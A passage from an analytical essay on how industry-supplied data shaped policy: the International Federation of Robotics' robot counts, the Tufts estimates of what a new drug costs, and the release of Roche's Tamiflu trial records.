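If a country starts the year with 100,000 robots, installs 15,000 and ends with 110,000, it has lost 5,000 robots, an annual loss rate of 5 per cent. In IFR's data, the rate averaged 4 per cent across countries and 7 per cent for the world. Graetz and Michaels, like many economists after them, rebuilt the stock from IFR's sales using a rate of 10 per cent, which would leave 105,000 robots in the example. The economists' rate is a convention for machinery in general, and IFR's results from its rule for removing robots from the stock, so neither is based on observing how long robots last.

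IFR's industry categories also match official ones poorly. IFR counts a robot that makes car tyres under the car-parts industry, whereas official statisticians class tyre factories under rubber and plastics. An economist who divides IFR's car-industry robots by the official number of car workers therefore counts the tyre robots but not the tyre workers, and overstates robot density. A more severe form of this mistake inflated China's figure. Jurkat and colleagues published a table that matches the two classifications as closely as possible, but some classes cannot be matched exactly.

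IFR counts every robot as one, however much it can do, but average prices suggest that robots differ widely. In 2019 the average robot cost about $22,000 in South Korea and about $50,000 in Germany, presumably because Korean factories buy many small ones. IFR used to publish a price index adjusted for quality, which fell by more than three quarters between 1990 and 2005. It stopped publishing the index because of the effort involved and because of competition rules.

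Florian Schneider's affiliations on the 2021 paper are Goethe University Frankfurt and VDMA, which houses IFR's statisticians and publishes their yearbook, so the paper is not an independent audit. VDMA also licenses the full dataset, according to the journal version (Jurkat, Klump and Schneider, 2022). The connection probably helped the research, since the paper reproduces internal IFR documents on how the statisticians move confidential figures between classes. Its findings are hardly flattering to IFR. I expect any bias to show less in the arithmetic than in the overall verdict that IFR's is "the only reliable data source" of its kind. The three researchers worked from the published dataset, not the companies' returns, so they could test how IFR classifies robots and accounts for their age, but not whether suppliers had reported the right number.

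### Checks against customs records and company surveys

Customs records are the obvious alternative to IFR's figures, since officials collect them for other purposes and no robot maker compiles them, but they are plainly worse for counting robots. Jurkat and colleagues compared IFR's installations with imports in Comtrade, the United Nations trade database. The installations correlate well with the value of imported robots (0.81, where 1 would be a perfect correlation) but poorly with their number (0.29). For Malaysia in 2015, Comtrade has 436,994 more robots than IFR, almost twice the number that IFR counted in the whole world that year. Customs officers probably use a broader definition of a robot. Customs records also omit robots that a country makes for itself, so Comtrade shows South Korea, a large producer, importing about 3,400 robots a year, while IFR has it installing about 19,500.

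National customs registers show trends similar to those in data from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR). In Denmark, Anders Humlum found that import records, a survey by the national statistics office and IFR's data gave similar pictures of how robots spread. In Norway and China, customs figures were higher than IFR's but rose in parallel. The Norwegian researchers suspected that IFR's figures were lower because some suppliers had not answered its survey.

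Surveys of employers are the most reassuring checks on data from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR). Germany's IAB Establishment Panel covers nearly 16,000 workplaces each year, and its 2018 ranking of manufacturing industries by robots per worker had a correlation of 0.96 with IFR's. A survey of whether 1,115 firms in two Chinese provinces used robots at all gave a correlation of 0.97. These surveys support IFR's account of which industries use robots, at least for recent years and within manufacturing.

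The German survey gives less support to the exposure formula, because only about 8 per cent of manufacturing plants used robots and the top 5 per cent of those plants owned more than half of the robots. The formula spreads an industry's robots evenly over its workers, so it assigns a share to a town with a car-parts factory whether or not that factory has ever bought one. Nancey Green Leigh and colleagues made this objection to Acemoglu and Restrepo in 2020. Using IFR's data for manufacturing only, in 352 metropolitan areas between 2010 and 2016, they found that one more robot per thousand workers was associated with 0.2 per cent more manufacturing jobs. Their period includes the recovery from the recession, which may explain part of the difference from Acemoglu and Restrepo's results.

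The US Census Bureau could in principle determine where the robots are, but it first added questions about robots to its annual survey of manufacturers for 2018, eleven years after the end of the period Acemoglu and Restrepo studied.

### Which findings depend on the data

Researchers have reached different conclusions about jobs from the same IFR dataset. Francesco Chiacchio and colleagues found that one more robot per thousand workers cut the employment rate in six EU countries by 0.16 to 0.20 percentage points, close to the American estimate. Philippe Aghion and colleagues found job losses in France. Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues found that new service jobs in Germany made up for the lost factory jobs, but that manufacturers hired fewer young people. An Italian study found no overall loss. Since all these studies use IFR's counts, the disagreement must come from differences in country,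 period and method.

The agreement between these studies is also weaker evidence than it appears, because studies that use the same dataset share its errors. If the IFR assigned too many robots to the car industry, every study would attribute too much of the effect on jobs to that industry.

The productivity result is more fragile than the steam-engine comparison suggests. Bekhtiar and colleagues (2021) found that robot density had barely changed outside manufacturing, so those industries contributed little information. When they excluded the non-manufacturing industries, the effect disappeared, but it returned when they controlled for the age and sex of each industry's workers. They found no effect for 2008 to 2015. They used IFR's own data, so the weakness comes from how few industries had many robots, and a better count would not remove it.

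Firm surveys let researchers compare manufacturers that use robots with those that do not. Koch and colleagues (2021) followed Spanish manufacturers from 1990 to 2016 and found that firms that adopted robots grew and took on more workers, while firms that did not adopt them lost jobs. The pattern held when they measured the spread of robots in each industry with IFR's stock figures instead of the survey. The adopters had already been performing better before they adopted robots, so some of the gain that industry studies credit to robots may come from strong firms taking business from weak ones.

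The Spanish finding does not contradict the American one, because an area can lose jobs overall while its robot users hire, if their competitors cut more jobs than they add. In Spain, the tax that the committee in Brussels wanted to examine would have fallen on the firms that were hiring, and paid to retrain people who had mostly worked for firms without robots. Lawmakers could not have seen this in IFR's industry totals, which combine both kinds of firm.

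## The industry-backed estimate of what a new drug costs

The best-known estimate of what it costs to develop a new drug starts from cost records that ten drug companies supplied in confidence. That makes it much harder to check than China's robot density, where anyone with two published numbers could find the error. Economists working with the Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development put the cost of a new drug at $802 million in 2003 and at about $2.6 billion in 2014. Drug companies quote such figures to explain why new medicines are expensive and to argue against price controls.

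Joseph DiMasi, the centre's director of economic analysis, produced both estimates with Ronald Hansen of the University of Rochester and Henry Grabowski of Duke University. They announced the newer one to the press in November 2014 with a set of slides, *Innovation in the Pharmaceutical Industry* (2014), and published the full paper in a journal in 2016. In between, a campaign group called the Union for Affordable Cancer Treatment sent DiMasi a list of questions, and the centre (Tufts CSDD) posted the letter with his reply.

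*Innovation in the pharmaceutical industry* (DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen, 2016) discloses that the centre receives unrestricted grants from drug and biotechnology companies and from firms that sell them services. The study itself had no outside funding. An unrestricted grant ties the centre to industry less closely than a commission would, since no company is paying for a particular result. But the centre depends on the industry for its data as well as some of its money, and it is not allowed to share the data with anyone else.

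### From ten companies' records to one average

The centre keeps a database of the drugs that the 50 largest companies have in development. DiMasi and colleagues took a random sample from it. Ten companies, five of them among the world's ten largest by sales, reported what they had spent on 106 of these drugs, all first tested in people between 1995 and 2007. The 2003 study had covered 68 drugs, also from ten companies.

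The companies reported their spending separately for each phase of human trials. On average a drug cost $25.3 million in phase I, which mainly tests safety, $58.6 million in phase II, which looks for signs that the drug works, and $255.4 million in phase III, the large trials meant to confirm it. About 59.5 per cent of the drugs that start phase I go on to phase II and 21.1 per cent reach phase III, so the expected trial cost of a drug that starts human testing is:

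25.3 + (0.595 × 58.6) + (0.211 × 255.4) ≈ $114 million

DiMasi and colleagues estimated from the histories of 1,442 drugs that only 11.83 per cent of drugs that start phase I win approval. The estimate for each approved drug therefore includes the cost of seven or eight failures, and dividing $114.2 million by 0.1183 gives $965 million per approved drug.

Companies often cannot assign the cost of laboratory research and animal tests, which come before the trials, to a single drug. The economists therefore used the companies' total budgets. After allowing for the gap of about five years between early research and the trials, they found that early research took 30.8 per cent of research spending. This adds $430 million per approved drug and brings the cash cost to $1,395 million.

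### What a dollar spent ten years earlier counts for

The step from $1.4 billion to $2.6 billion is capital cost. A company that spends money on a drug cannot invest it elsewhere while it waits for approval, and economists count the return it gives up as part of the cost. The capitalised cost is the money spent plus that return:

capitalised cost = money spent × (1 + annual return)^(years until approval)

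DiMasi and colleagues used a return of 10.5 per cent a year after inflation. At that rate, a dollar spent ten years before approval counts as 1.105¹⁰, or $2.71, and a dollar spent five years before counts as $1.65. Early research happens on average a little over nine years before approval, so its $430 million becomes $1,098 million. The $965 million for trials becomes $1,460 million, which brings the total to $2,558 million. (The figure of 2,588 in the paper's abstract is a misprint.) About 45 per cent of the total is therefore the assumed return rather than money companies spent.

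The 10.5 per cent rate comes from the returns that investors expect from publicly traded drug companies, which DiMasi and colleagues estimated at between 9.4 and 11.8 per cent from 1994 to 2010. Their total falls to $2,082 million at a rate of 7 per cent, and to $1,653 million at 3 per cent, a rate that governments often use for public projects.

Some critics reject capital cost altogether. Marcia Angell, a former editor of the New England Journal of Medicine, argued in a 2005 book that drug companies must spend money on research to stay in business, so they give nothing up by doing so. DiMasi and colleagues answer that research is an investment like any other. They are right about this, because nobody would invest money for ten years, with a high chance of losing it, to get only the same sum back. But a voter who hears that a drug "costs $2.6 billion" will surely take that to mean cash spent.

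The Tufts figures of $1.4 billion and $2.56 billion both include the cost of failed drugs, and differ only because the second adds the cost of capital. Specialists also get this difference wrong. *Rethinking pharmaceutical development* (2025), an article proposing non-profit drug development, gives $1.4 billion as the cost without failed drugs and $2.56 billion as the cost with them.

The estimate rose by 145 per cent in constant dollars between the two studies. DiMasi and colleagues calculate that the fall in the success rate, from 21.5 per cent in the 2003 study, would have raised the cost by 57 per cent on its own, and that higher spending on each trial phase would have raised it by 82 per cent. They suggest that the success rate may have fallen because regulators became more cautious, or because companies took on harder diseases and pursued more compounds whose chances were unclear. If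 the last explanation is right, part of the increase in cost reflects which projects companies chose rather than how hard it is to make any given drug.

### The objections and DiMasi's replies

Donald Light and Rebecca Warburton criticized the 2003 study's data in *Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence* (2005). They pointed out that companies gain from a high estimate and probably knew how the industry would use the survey. The survey's design did not allow independent review of the reported costs, so the study's economists could not rule out that companies had overstated them. Companies also keep their books in different ways, and ten firms that agreed to take part are not a random sample. Knowledge Ecology International, an advocacy group for access to medicines, has made the same complaint about the 2016 paper, calling its sample "highly opaque".

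The strongest evidence in the reply by DiMasi, Hansen and Grabowski (2005) came from the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress until 1995. In 1993 the office had checked their previous study against its own surveys and industry employment data, and concluded that the study gave "a reasonably accurate picture" of average cash spending. But that study covered drugs first tested between 1970 and 1982, and the office had warned that firms might overstate their costs for political reasons. DiMasi and colleagues also argued that companies had little reason to lie, because everyone familiar with the business already agreed that developing drugs was slow, risky and expensive. This argument is weak, because a company can believe all of that and still overstate its costs.

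Their reply on tax is better. Critics wanted to subtract from the estimate the tax that companies save by deducting research spending from their profits. The three economists answered that they had presented the estimate as pre-tax, and that a tax on profits has to let any business deduct its expenses. Research tax credits, which are real subsidies, came to about 2 per cent of large companies' research spending.

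The strongest defence of the estimate compares it with the industry's total spending. In the 2016 paper, DiMasi and colleagues multiplied their cash cost by the number of drugs that members of PhRMA, the American industry's trade association, had brought to approval. The result was only 57 per cent of what those members said they had spent on developing drugs of their own. If the ten companies had greatly inflated the costs they reported, the result would probably have been much closer to the total or above it. The total research spending the ten companies reported was also no higher than the figures in their audited accounts.

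A cruder calculation supports the same conclusion. The paper cites a forecast that the industry would spend about $171 billion on research worldwide in 2014, and counts 39 new therapeutic drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved that year. That is more than $4 billion per approval. Much of the money went on older medicines or on drugs for other markets, but the figure makes it hard to believe that the true cash cost of a new drug, including failures, is only a few hundred million dollars.

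### Estimates from outside the industry

Christopher Adams and Van Brantner, economists at the Federal Trade Commission, were the first to check the $802 million independently. In 2006 they used success rates and development times from a commercial database and estimated $868 million, also in 2000 dollars. But they used Tufts's own figures for the cost of each trial phase, so they had not tested the confidential part of the estimate. In 2010 they replaced those figures with estimates from companies' published research spending, and the total rose to $1.2 billion, about 50 per cent above the Tufts estimate. This counts against the suspicion that Tufts simply produced the figure its industry backers wanted.

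Later estimates were mostly lower. Vinay Prasad and Sham Mailankody (2017) studied ten companies that had each brought a first cancer drug to market, and added up the research spending each had reported to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) along the way. The median was $648 million in cash, or $780 million in 2018 prices with a 7 per cent cost of capital included. The industry protested at once. In a statement published by Bionity (*US publication provides wrong calculation of development costs of cancer drugs*), Siegfried Throm of the German drug makers' association said the study was "not a serious contribution" to the debate.

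The main objection was sound, although it came from a source connected to the industry. Manning (2017), in *Poorly executed analyses of drug research*, written for the consultancy Bates White, noted that the sample left out companies that never launch a drug. The sample's data implied a success rate of about 23 per cent, compared with 5.1 per cent for cancer drugs in one industry analysis. Researchers with no connection to the industry later agreed that most of the ten companies seemed to have done better than average.

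In *Estimated Research and Development Investment Needed to Bring a New Medicine to Market*, Wouters, McKee and Luyten searched SEC filings for spending data on all 355 new drugs that the FDA approved between 2009 and 2018 and found usable data for 63. They divided the spending in each phase by the chance that a drug in that phase would win approval, then added the cost of capital at 10.5 per cent, the rate Tufts used. In March 2020 they reported a median of $985 million and a mean of $1,336 million per drug.

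Both numbers were wrong, and the corrected figures are a median of $1,142 million and a mean of $1,559 million. The mistake came from another team's work on success rates. In *Corrigendum* (2018), Wong, Siah and Lo attributed wrong numbers in their tables to "a formatting issue in Excel" and added that the PDF and web versions of their article had not matched. Wouters and colleagues used one of the wrong rates more than a year after that correction. They assumed that 35.1 per cent of drugs entering phase II win approval, when the right figure was 21.0 per cent, and so included the cost of too few phase II failures for each approved drug. They explained the problem in a letter, *Errors in source data for study of drug development costs* (2022), and the journal corrected the paper on 20 September 2022.

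A reader could have spotted the error with one division. If 13.8 per cent of drugs entering phase I win approval, and 35.1 per cent of those entering phase II do, then only 39 per cent can have passed from phase I to phase II. The two other sets of success rates in the same table imply 63 and 64 per cent, and the corrected rate implies 66. As with robot density, the check was possible because the researchers had published their inputs. Outsiders would not be able to detect an error of the same size in one company's return to Tufts.

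After the correction, *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)* (2023) still quoted the uncorrected median of $985.3 million, and LSE's 2020 press release, *Average cost of developing a new drug*, still has the original figures.

Two later studies used other methods. In one, *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US*, Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues (2024), who worked partly for the US health department, combined public and proprietary data for 2000 to 2018. Their mean cost per drug was $173 million for the approved drug alone, $516 million including failures, and $879 million including failures and the cost of capital.

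RAND researchers (2025), in *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development*, divided all the research spending that companies reported to the SEC, including overheads and early research, by the number of months that patients had spent in the companies' trials. They used this cost per patient-month to estimate the cost of developing 38 drugs. Including failures and the cost of capital, the median was $708 million and the mean $1.31 billion. Leaving out two drugs cut the mean by 26 per cent, to a little under $1 billion.

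Each full cost in the table includes failures and the cost of capital. The costs are in the prices that the researchers used, except for Prasad and Mailankody's, which Wouters and colleagues converted to 2018 prices. The older figures would be higher in today's money.

| Estimate | Where the spending data come from | Mean or median | Full cost, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tufts, 2003 | Confidential returns on 68 drugs | Mean | 802 |
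| Adams and Brantner, 2006 | The same returns, with other success rates | Mean | 868 |
| DiMasi and colleagues, 2016 | Confidential returns on 106 drugs | Mean | 2,558 |
| Prasad and Mailankody, 2017 | SEC filings, 10 cancer drugs | Median | 780 |
| Wouters and colleagues, corrected 2022 | SEC filings, 63 drugs | Median | 1,142 |
| | | Mean | 1,559 |
| Sertkaya and colleagues, 2024 | Public and proprietary sources | Mean | 879 |
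| RAND, 2025 | SEC filings, 38 drugs | Median | 708 |
| | | Mean | 1,310 |

### Why the estimates differ so much

Definitions alone can change the estimated cost of a new drug by a factor of five. Sertkaya and colleagues get both $173 million and $879 million from the same data, depending on whether they include failures and the cost of capital. A campaigner quoting the lower figure and a lobbyist quoting the higher one could both be citing the study correctly.

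The gap between Tufts and Wouters is more instructive, because both include the cost of failed drugs in the cost of each approved one and both use a 10.5 per cent cost of capital. In 2018 prices the Tufts estimate is about $2.8 billion, nearly two and a half times Wouters's corrected median of $1.142 billion. Using Wouters's mean instead closes part of the gap, because a few very expensive drugs raise it to $1.559 billion.

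Early research explains more of the gap between the two estimates. Company filings often omit it because firms do not assign laboratory work to a particular drug. When Wouters and colleagues assumed, as Tufts does, that early research makes up 42.9 per cent of the full cost of every drug, their mean rose to $2,601 million. That is close to the Tufts figure, but it is an upper limit because it counts early research twice for drugs bought from other firms, whose purchase price already covered that work. Without those drugs, the mean was $2,123 million.

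So the largest source of disagreement is early spending, which neither side can measure drug by drug. For the 19 drugs whose filings reported it, its median share of the full cost was 9.6 per cent. Tufts's share of 42.9 per cent comes from company budgets, which include failed research. The true share is probably between the two, and nearer to Tufts's, because someone has to pay for that research too.

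Much of the remaining difference comes from the samples. Wouters and colleagues could use only companies that report spending by drug. These tend to be small, while large companies publish a single total. Smaller firms may run leaner trials. Costs also varied by disease, with a median of $766 million for drugs that act on the nervous system and $2,772 million for cancer and immune drugs. Single drugs ranged from $143 million for Mytesi to $7,424 million for Dupixent. Because costs vary so widely, an estimate from a sample of ten drugs, or even 38, can easily be far from the industry's average.

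The mean and the median are useful for different purposes. The RAND researchers prefer the median because it describes a typical drug. But an industry that has to recover all its spending must earn, on average, the mean cost for each drug approved, so the mean is the better guide to whether prices can sustain research at its present level.

Reviews of the literature give a range of costs instead of choosing one estimate. *Research and Development in the Pharmaceutical Industry*, a 2021 report from the Congressional Budget Office, gives a range from less than $1 billion to more than $2 billion per new drug. Simoens and Huys (2021), in *R&D Costs of New Medicines*, found published estimates from $944 million to $2,826 million in 2019 prices.

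### The fight over Medicare prices

Until 2022 American law barred Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, from negotiating prices with drug makers under its prescription programme. The industry defended the ban by arguing that lower prices would leave too little money for research, and the Tufts estimate supported this argument with a figure for the cost of research. In its critique *Pharmaceutical Research Costs*, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen writes that the industry has always answered public anger over prices by saying that it must recoup its research spending. The group describes the $2.6 billion figure as the latest in a long line of estimates that the industry helped to fund.

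The argument is incomplete because the money a company has already spent on a drug does not change with the price it charges afterwards. The company will charge what buyers will pay, whether the drug cost $200 million or $5 billion to develop. *Association of Research and Development Investments With Treatment Costs for New Drugs* (2022) tested this on the same 63 drugs that Wouters and colleagues had studied, and found that research spending did not explain the differences in list prices. Expected prices still affect whether companies develop new drugs, and Congress needed to know how many fewer would be developed.

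An average cost per drug cannot answer that question. In 2019 the Congressional Budget Office used past research on how the number of new drugs had responded to changes in industry revenue, according to OHE (2022). That paper is a critique by the Office of Health Economics, a London research body founded by the British drug industry's trade association. The budget office then built a model of companies' decisions, written by Christopher Adams, who had tested the Tufts figure at the Federal Trade Commission.

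*CBO's Simulation Model of New Drug Development* (Adams 2021) models a company that decides before each trial phase whether the profit it expects justifies the next round of spending. It sets the cost of capital at 8.6 per cent, a rate at which the Tufts total would be about $2.3 billion instead of $2.6 billion. The model still needs trial costs and success rates, the kind of data that Tufts collects, and Adams thanks DiMasi among others. But the headline average plays no part in a company's decision, because the money spent on earlier phases is already gone when the company decides on the next.

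Adams tested a policy resembling H.R. 3, a House bill that would have made the health secretary negotiate prices and capped them at 120 per cent of prices abroad. The policy would cut expected returns on the most profitable fifth of drugs by 15 to 25 per cent. At the upper end, there would be two fewer new drugs in the first decade, 23 fewer in the second and 34 (8 per cent) fewer in the third, according to DCAT Value Chain Insights' *Drug Pricing Reform*. The range over all three decades was 21 to 59 fewer drugs, according to RAPS's *CBO: Proposed Medicare pricing plan could curb drug development* (2021).

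In August 2022 Congress passed a narrower measure, the Inflation Reduction Act, which lets Medicare negotiate prices for a limited number of older drugs each year. The budget office expected it to reduce the number of new drugs over thirty years by about 13, out of some 1,300. The first negotiated prices, for ten drugs, took effect on 1 January 2026.

The industry's side had criticized the model before the act passed. OHE's *Is the revised Congressional Budget Office model of new drug development fit for purpose?* called it "an academic exercise" that should not guide policy until the CBO had refined and validated it. That is a fair demand of any thirty-year forecast, and it applies equally to the industry's own warnings. The CBO still uses the model for bills that affect drug development.

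The act also gave the government cost data that Tufts's critics never had. A company whose drug Medicare selects must report what it spent on developing that drug and how much of the money it has recouped, and the negotiators must take this into account. They can therefore use the costs of that particular drug instead of relying on an industry average. Outsiders still cannot check these reports in detail because the law protects company secrets, much as companies long kept the full records of their drug trials from the doctors and governments that relied on the results.

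## Tamiflu: stockpiles bought on company trial summaries

Unlike the cost records that drug companies gave to Tufts, the trial records for Tamiflu, a flu medicine sold by the Swiss company Roche, eventually reached independent researchers. The researchers had been asking for them since 2009, but governments had already bought their stockpiles by the time the full records arrived.

### Twenty-seven hospital admissions

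Roche tested Tamiflu (oseltamivir) in several trials in the late 1990s. Each was too small to show whether the drug prevents rare events such as hospital admission. Kaiser, Wat and colleagues (2003), in *Impact of oseltamivir treatment on influenza-related lower respiratory tract complications and hospitalizations*, therefore pooled ten of them, with 3,564 patients. Among patients with confirmed flu, 4.6 per cent on the drug developed a chest complication that needed antibiotics, against 10.3 per cent on placebo. The claim that Tamiflu keeps people out of hospital rested on 27 admissions, 9 among the 1,350 patients on the drug (0.7 per cent) and 18 among the 1,063 on placebo (1.7 per cent).

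Health agencies widely repeated the claim that Tamiflu would reduce complications or hospital stays. *The Imperative to Share Clinical Study Reports* (Doshi, Jefferson and Del Mar, 2012) lists such claims by the US Department of Health and Human Services, the committee that advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention on flu, the Australian drug regulator and the European Medicines Agency (EMA), and traces most, perhaps all, of them to the 2003 article. The United States had stockpiled nearly $1.5 billion worth of the drug before the swine flu pandemic of 2009.

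Britain's Department of Health spent £560 million on two flu drugs between 2006–07 and 2012–13, £424 million of it on Tamiflu and £136 million on a rival, Relenza, according to *Lack of consensus over how well Tamiflu actually works* (2014), by Parliament's Public Accounts Committee. The department later wrote off £74 million of Tamiflu because the health service had not recorded whether returned packs had stayed below 25°C, a loss that trial data could not have prevented.

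The department's 2008 business case used its expert advisers' assumption that the drugs would cut complications and deaths by 40 to 50 per cent. For complications, this range is a little below the reduction Kaiser and colleagues reported, but for deaths it had hardly any support from trials. The review *The Value of Neuraminidase Inhibitors* points out that trials of this class of drugs were neither designed nor large enough to measure effects on deaths. The committee concluded that the size of the stockpile reflected judgement rather than evidence.

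Poorer countries also bought Tamiflu. Colombia paid about $16 million for more than a million doses in 2009, and most of them expired unused, according to *Lack of transparency in clinical trials*.

*Prompt Oseltamivir Therapy Reduces Medical Care and Mortality*, a study of Asian insurance records, also appears to describe the pooled analysis as a single trial. It cites an earlier "double blind prospective trial involving 3564 flu patients". The number and findings match the 2003 article, which pooled ten trials and included about 1,150 patients without confirmed flu.

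### Four years of requests to Roche

Cochrane, an international network of researchers who review medical evidence, had included the ten trials in an earlier review of flu drugs. When critics questioned this, the reviewers tried to verify the trials but could not. Eight of the ten had never appeared in a journal. Roche had funded the other two, and its employees and paid experts had written them up. The reviewers excluded the eight unpublished trials. In December 2009 they reported in the BMJ, a British medical journal, that they had too little evidence to say whether Tamiflu prevents complications.

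They now wanted the clinical study reports, which companies write for regulators about each trial. A report contains the trial's plan, every change to it, the analysis and the tables of results. It runs to hundreds or thousands of pages, compared with perhaps ten for a journal article.

Roche first declined to share the data in October 2009 because another group was doing a similar analysis. It then offered the data under a confidentiality agreement that, according to Doshi and colleagues, would have kept both the data and the agreement itself secret. The reviewers refused to sign. On 8 December 2009 Roche publicly promised to provide "full study reports" for the ten trials within days. It sent about 3,200 pages, a fraction of the whole. Over the next year and a half the company replied that the reviewers might lack independence, that they had copied journalists into emails, and that they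 already had all the detail they needed.

The BMJ also pressed Roche to release its trial data. The journal's editor wrote to a member of Roche's board that the reviewers knew of at least 123 trials, and that 60 per cent of the patient data from Roche's completed late-stage treatment trials remained unpublished (Godlee, *Open letter to Roche about oseltamivir trial data*, 2012). The journal opened a website for the correspondence. It also announced that from January 2013 it would publish a trial of a drug or device only if the researchers promised to share anonymised patient data on reasonable request (CIDRAP News, *BMJ renews pressure on Roche to release all Tamiflu trial data*, 2012).

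Roche answered that almost 80 per cent of its Tamiflu data was already public. Both figures could be right, because Godlee counted what had appeared in print from one kind of trial, whereas Roche counted all its clinical data and included reports it had put online.

Roche's better argument was that two Harvard researchers, Miguel Hernán and Marc Lipsitch, had signed its agreement, received the full reports and published their own analysis in 2011. They found 37 per cent fewer chest complications in patients with confirmed flu, which supports the direction of the 2003 result, although Kaiser and colleagues had reported a 55 per cent reduction. But the agreement stopped Hernán and Lipsitch from sharing the data, so readers were no better able to check the new figure than the old one.

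Some observers disliked the campaign. Social Science Space's *Tamiflu and the Ethics of the British Medical Journal* (2014) attributes the headlines about wasted money partly to "circulation wars" between leading journals. The BMJ did have something to gain and was hardly neutral by 2012. But its interest was in getting the records released, and anyone could then use them, including people who thought the BMJ was wrong.

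### What the study reports contained

The EMA gave the reviewers tens of thousands of pages in 2011 under its document access rules, and by January 2014 Roche was sending complete reports. The reviewers learned from these documents that patients had suffered serious adverse events in trials whose published papers mentioned none. They also found out what was in the placebo capsules, which may not have been inert, and how Roche had decided whether a case of pneumonia was a complication of flu or a side effect.

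*Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children* (Jefferson, Jones and colleagues, April 2014) reports a formal analysis of 20 Tamiflu trials with 9,623 participants. The researchers had collected 107 study reports on Tamiflu and Relenza. They told the doctors' magazine Pulse that theirs was the first Cochrane review based only on study reports and regulators' comments (*Gold standard review casts further doubt on benefit of antivirals for flu*).

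Adults who took Tamiflu began to feel better 16.8 hours sooner, after 6.3 days instead of 7. The drug had no significant effect on hospital admissions. It caused vomiting in about one adult in 22 and nausea in one in 28. People who took it as a precaution were about 3 percentage points less likely to develop flu symptoms.

The pneumonia results are the clearest example of what the journal articles had hidden. Patients on the drug reported about one case fewer per hundred. But no trial had defined pneumonia, and none of the treatment trials reported an effect on pneumonia confirmed by X-ray. In the five trials that used a more detailed diagnostic form, the difference was not significant. Jefferson and colleagues concluded that it was impossible to tell from the trials whether the drug prevents complications. Many newspaper readers took away the stronger claim that Tamiflu does not work.

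The best estimate was that Tamiflu reduced hospital admissions by 0.15 percentage points, with a range from a reduction of 0.91 points to an increase of 0.78. About 1.7 per cent of the placebo patients in the 2003 analysis went to hospital, so a reduction of 0.91 points would roughly halve the risk. The trials were therefore consistent with either a large benefit or none.

### Why later analyses disagree

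Dobson, Whitley and colleagues (2015) replied a year later with *Oseltamivir treatment for influenza in adults*, a Lancet analysis of the records of 4,328 individual patients in nine Roche trials. In patients with confirmed flu, the drug shortened symptoms by 25.2 hours and cut hospital admissions from 1.7 to 0.6 per cent. The Multiparty Group for Advice on Science, a foundation, paid for the analysis. But Hanula, Bortolussi-Courval and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Oseltamivir Used to Prevent Hospitalization in Outpatients With Influenza*, class both it and the 2003 analysis as supported by the manufacturer.

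The disagreement nearly disappears when both sides count the same people, so funding need not explain it. For everyone in the trials, whether or not they turned out to have flu, Dobson and colleagues give a figure of 17.8 hours and Cochrane gives 16.8.

| Analysis | Patients counted | Symptoms shortened by | Hospital admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaiser and colleagues, 2003 | Confirmed flu | | 0.7% on the drug, 1.7% on placebo |
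| Jefferson and colleagues, 2014 | All patients | 16.8 hours | No significant difference |
| Dobson and colleagues, 2015 | Confirmed flu | 25.2 hours | 0.6% on the drug, 1.7% on placebo |
| | All patients | 17.8 hours | |
| Hanula and colleagues, 2023 | Confirmed flu | | 21% lower on the drug (range 52% lower to 29% higher) |

In the 2003 analysis, the gap in hospital admissions between the drug and placebo is noticeably smaller when all patients are counted than when only confirmed flu cases are. Roughly 1.1 per cent of all patients on the drug went to hospital, against 1.7 per cent on placebo. Counting only confirmed cases seems sensible because nobody expects a flu drug to help against a cold, and the patients without flu gained little from it, with 1.9 per cent of those on the drug going to hospital against 1.7 per cent on placebo.

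The difficulty is how the trials confirmed flu. A patient counted as infected if the laboratory grew the virus from a sample, or if their flu antibodies had risen fourfold about a month later. Jefferson and colleagues found that fewer patients on Tamiflu had this rise, so the drug may change who counts as infected. A treated patient who went to hospital but showed no rise in antibodies could drop out of the comparison, while the same patient on placebo might have stayed in. With 9 admissions in one group and 18 in the other, moving three or four people would change the comparison substantially.

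Hanula and colleagues partially tested this by combining nine Roche trials, most of them taken from the study reports the campaign had made public, with six sponsored by other companies or public bodies. Among the 6,166 patients with confirmed flu, Tamiflu did not significantly reduce first admissions to hospital. In the Roche trials alone it halved them, but when the researchers counted every patient in those trials, with or without confirmed flu, the reduction shrank to 32 per cent and could have been due to chance. This result would be expected if the antibody rule had exaggerated the drug's benefit, but also if the drug works only against flu, and the test cannot distinguish between the two. They mention other possible reasons why the older trials show better results, including the spread of resistant viruses since then.

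A trial large enough to show whether Tamiflu reduces hospital admissions is feasible. Hanula and colleagues calculate that a trial would need 30,716 patients to detect a 30 per cent reduction if 1 per cent of patients normally go to hospital, or 15,232 among people at higher risk. A British trial of an early Covid-19 treatment recruited 25,783 people in under five months. A government that spent £424 million on Tamiflu could probably have paid for such a trial with a small part of that sum.

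Defenders of stockpiles now rely mostly on evidence from patients already in hospital. Among 11,073 adults with flu in 30 Canadian hospitals between 2015 and 2023, 3.5 per cent of those treated early with Tamiflu died, against 4.9 per cent of those who got only supportive care, according to a summary by JUCM, an urgent-care journal. Doctors chose whom to treat, so the two groups may have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for. *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* nevertheless relies on evidence of this sort to recommend keeping stockpiles for severe cases. That is a reasonable case for insurance against a rare disaster, but it supports a different stockpile from the British one, which the department had planned to be large enough for 80 per cent of the population.

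### What the regulators had seen

The American drug regulator, the FDA, approved Tamiflu in 1999 based on the same trials that Kaiser and colleagues pooled. It concluded that Roche had not shown that the drug reduces complications, and it required the company to say so on the label. In April 2000 it cited Roche for breaking the law by claiming otherwise. The article on which the other agencies relied was published at least three years later.

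The regulator had the trial reports, and the stockpiling agencies had a journal article that summarised them. Secrecy is only part of the explanation, though, because the label was public and any official at the Department of Health and Human Services could have read it. The FDA is part of that department but, according to Doshi and colleagues, never challenged the department's far more ambitious claims.

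European regulators had seen less. Roche did not give the EMA full reports on at least 15 Tamiflu trials, apparently because the agency had not asked for them. Britain's medicines regulator nevertheless told the Public Accounts Committee it was confident that European regulators had received everything. Cochrane then sent the committee a table showing that the EMA held nothing for many large trials.

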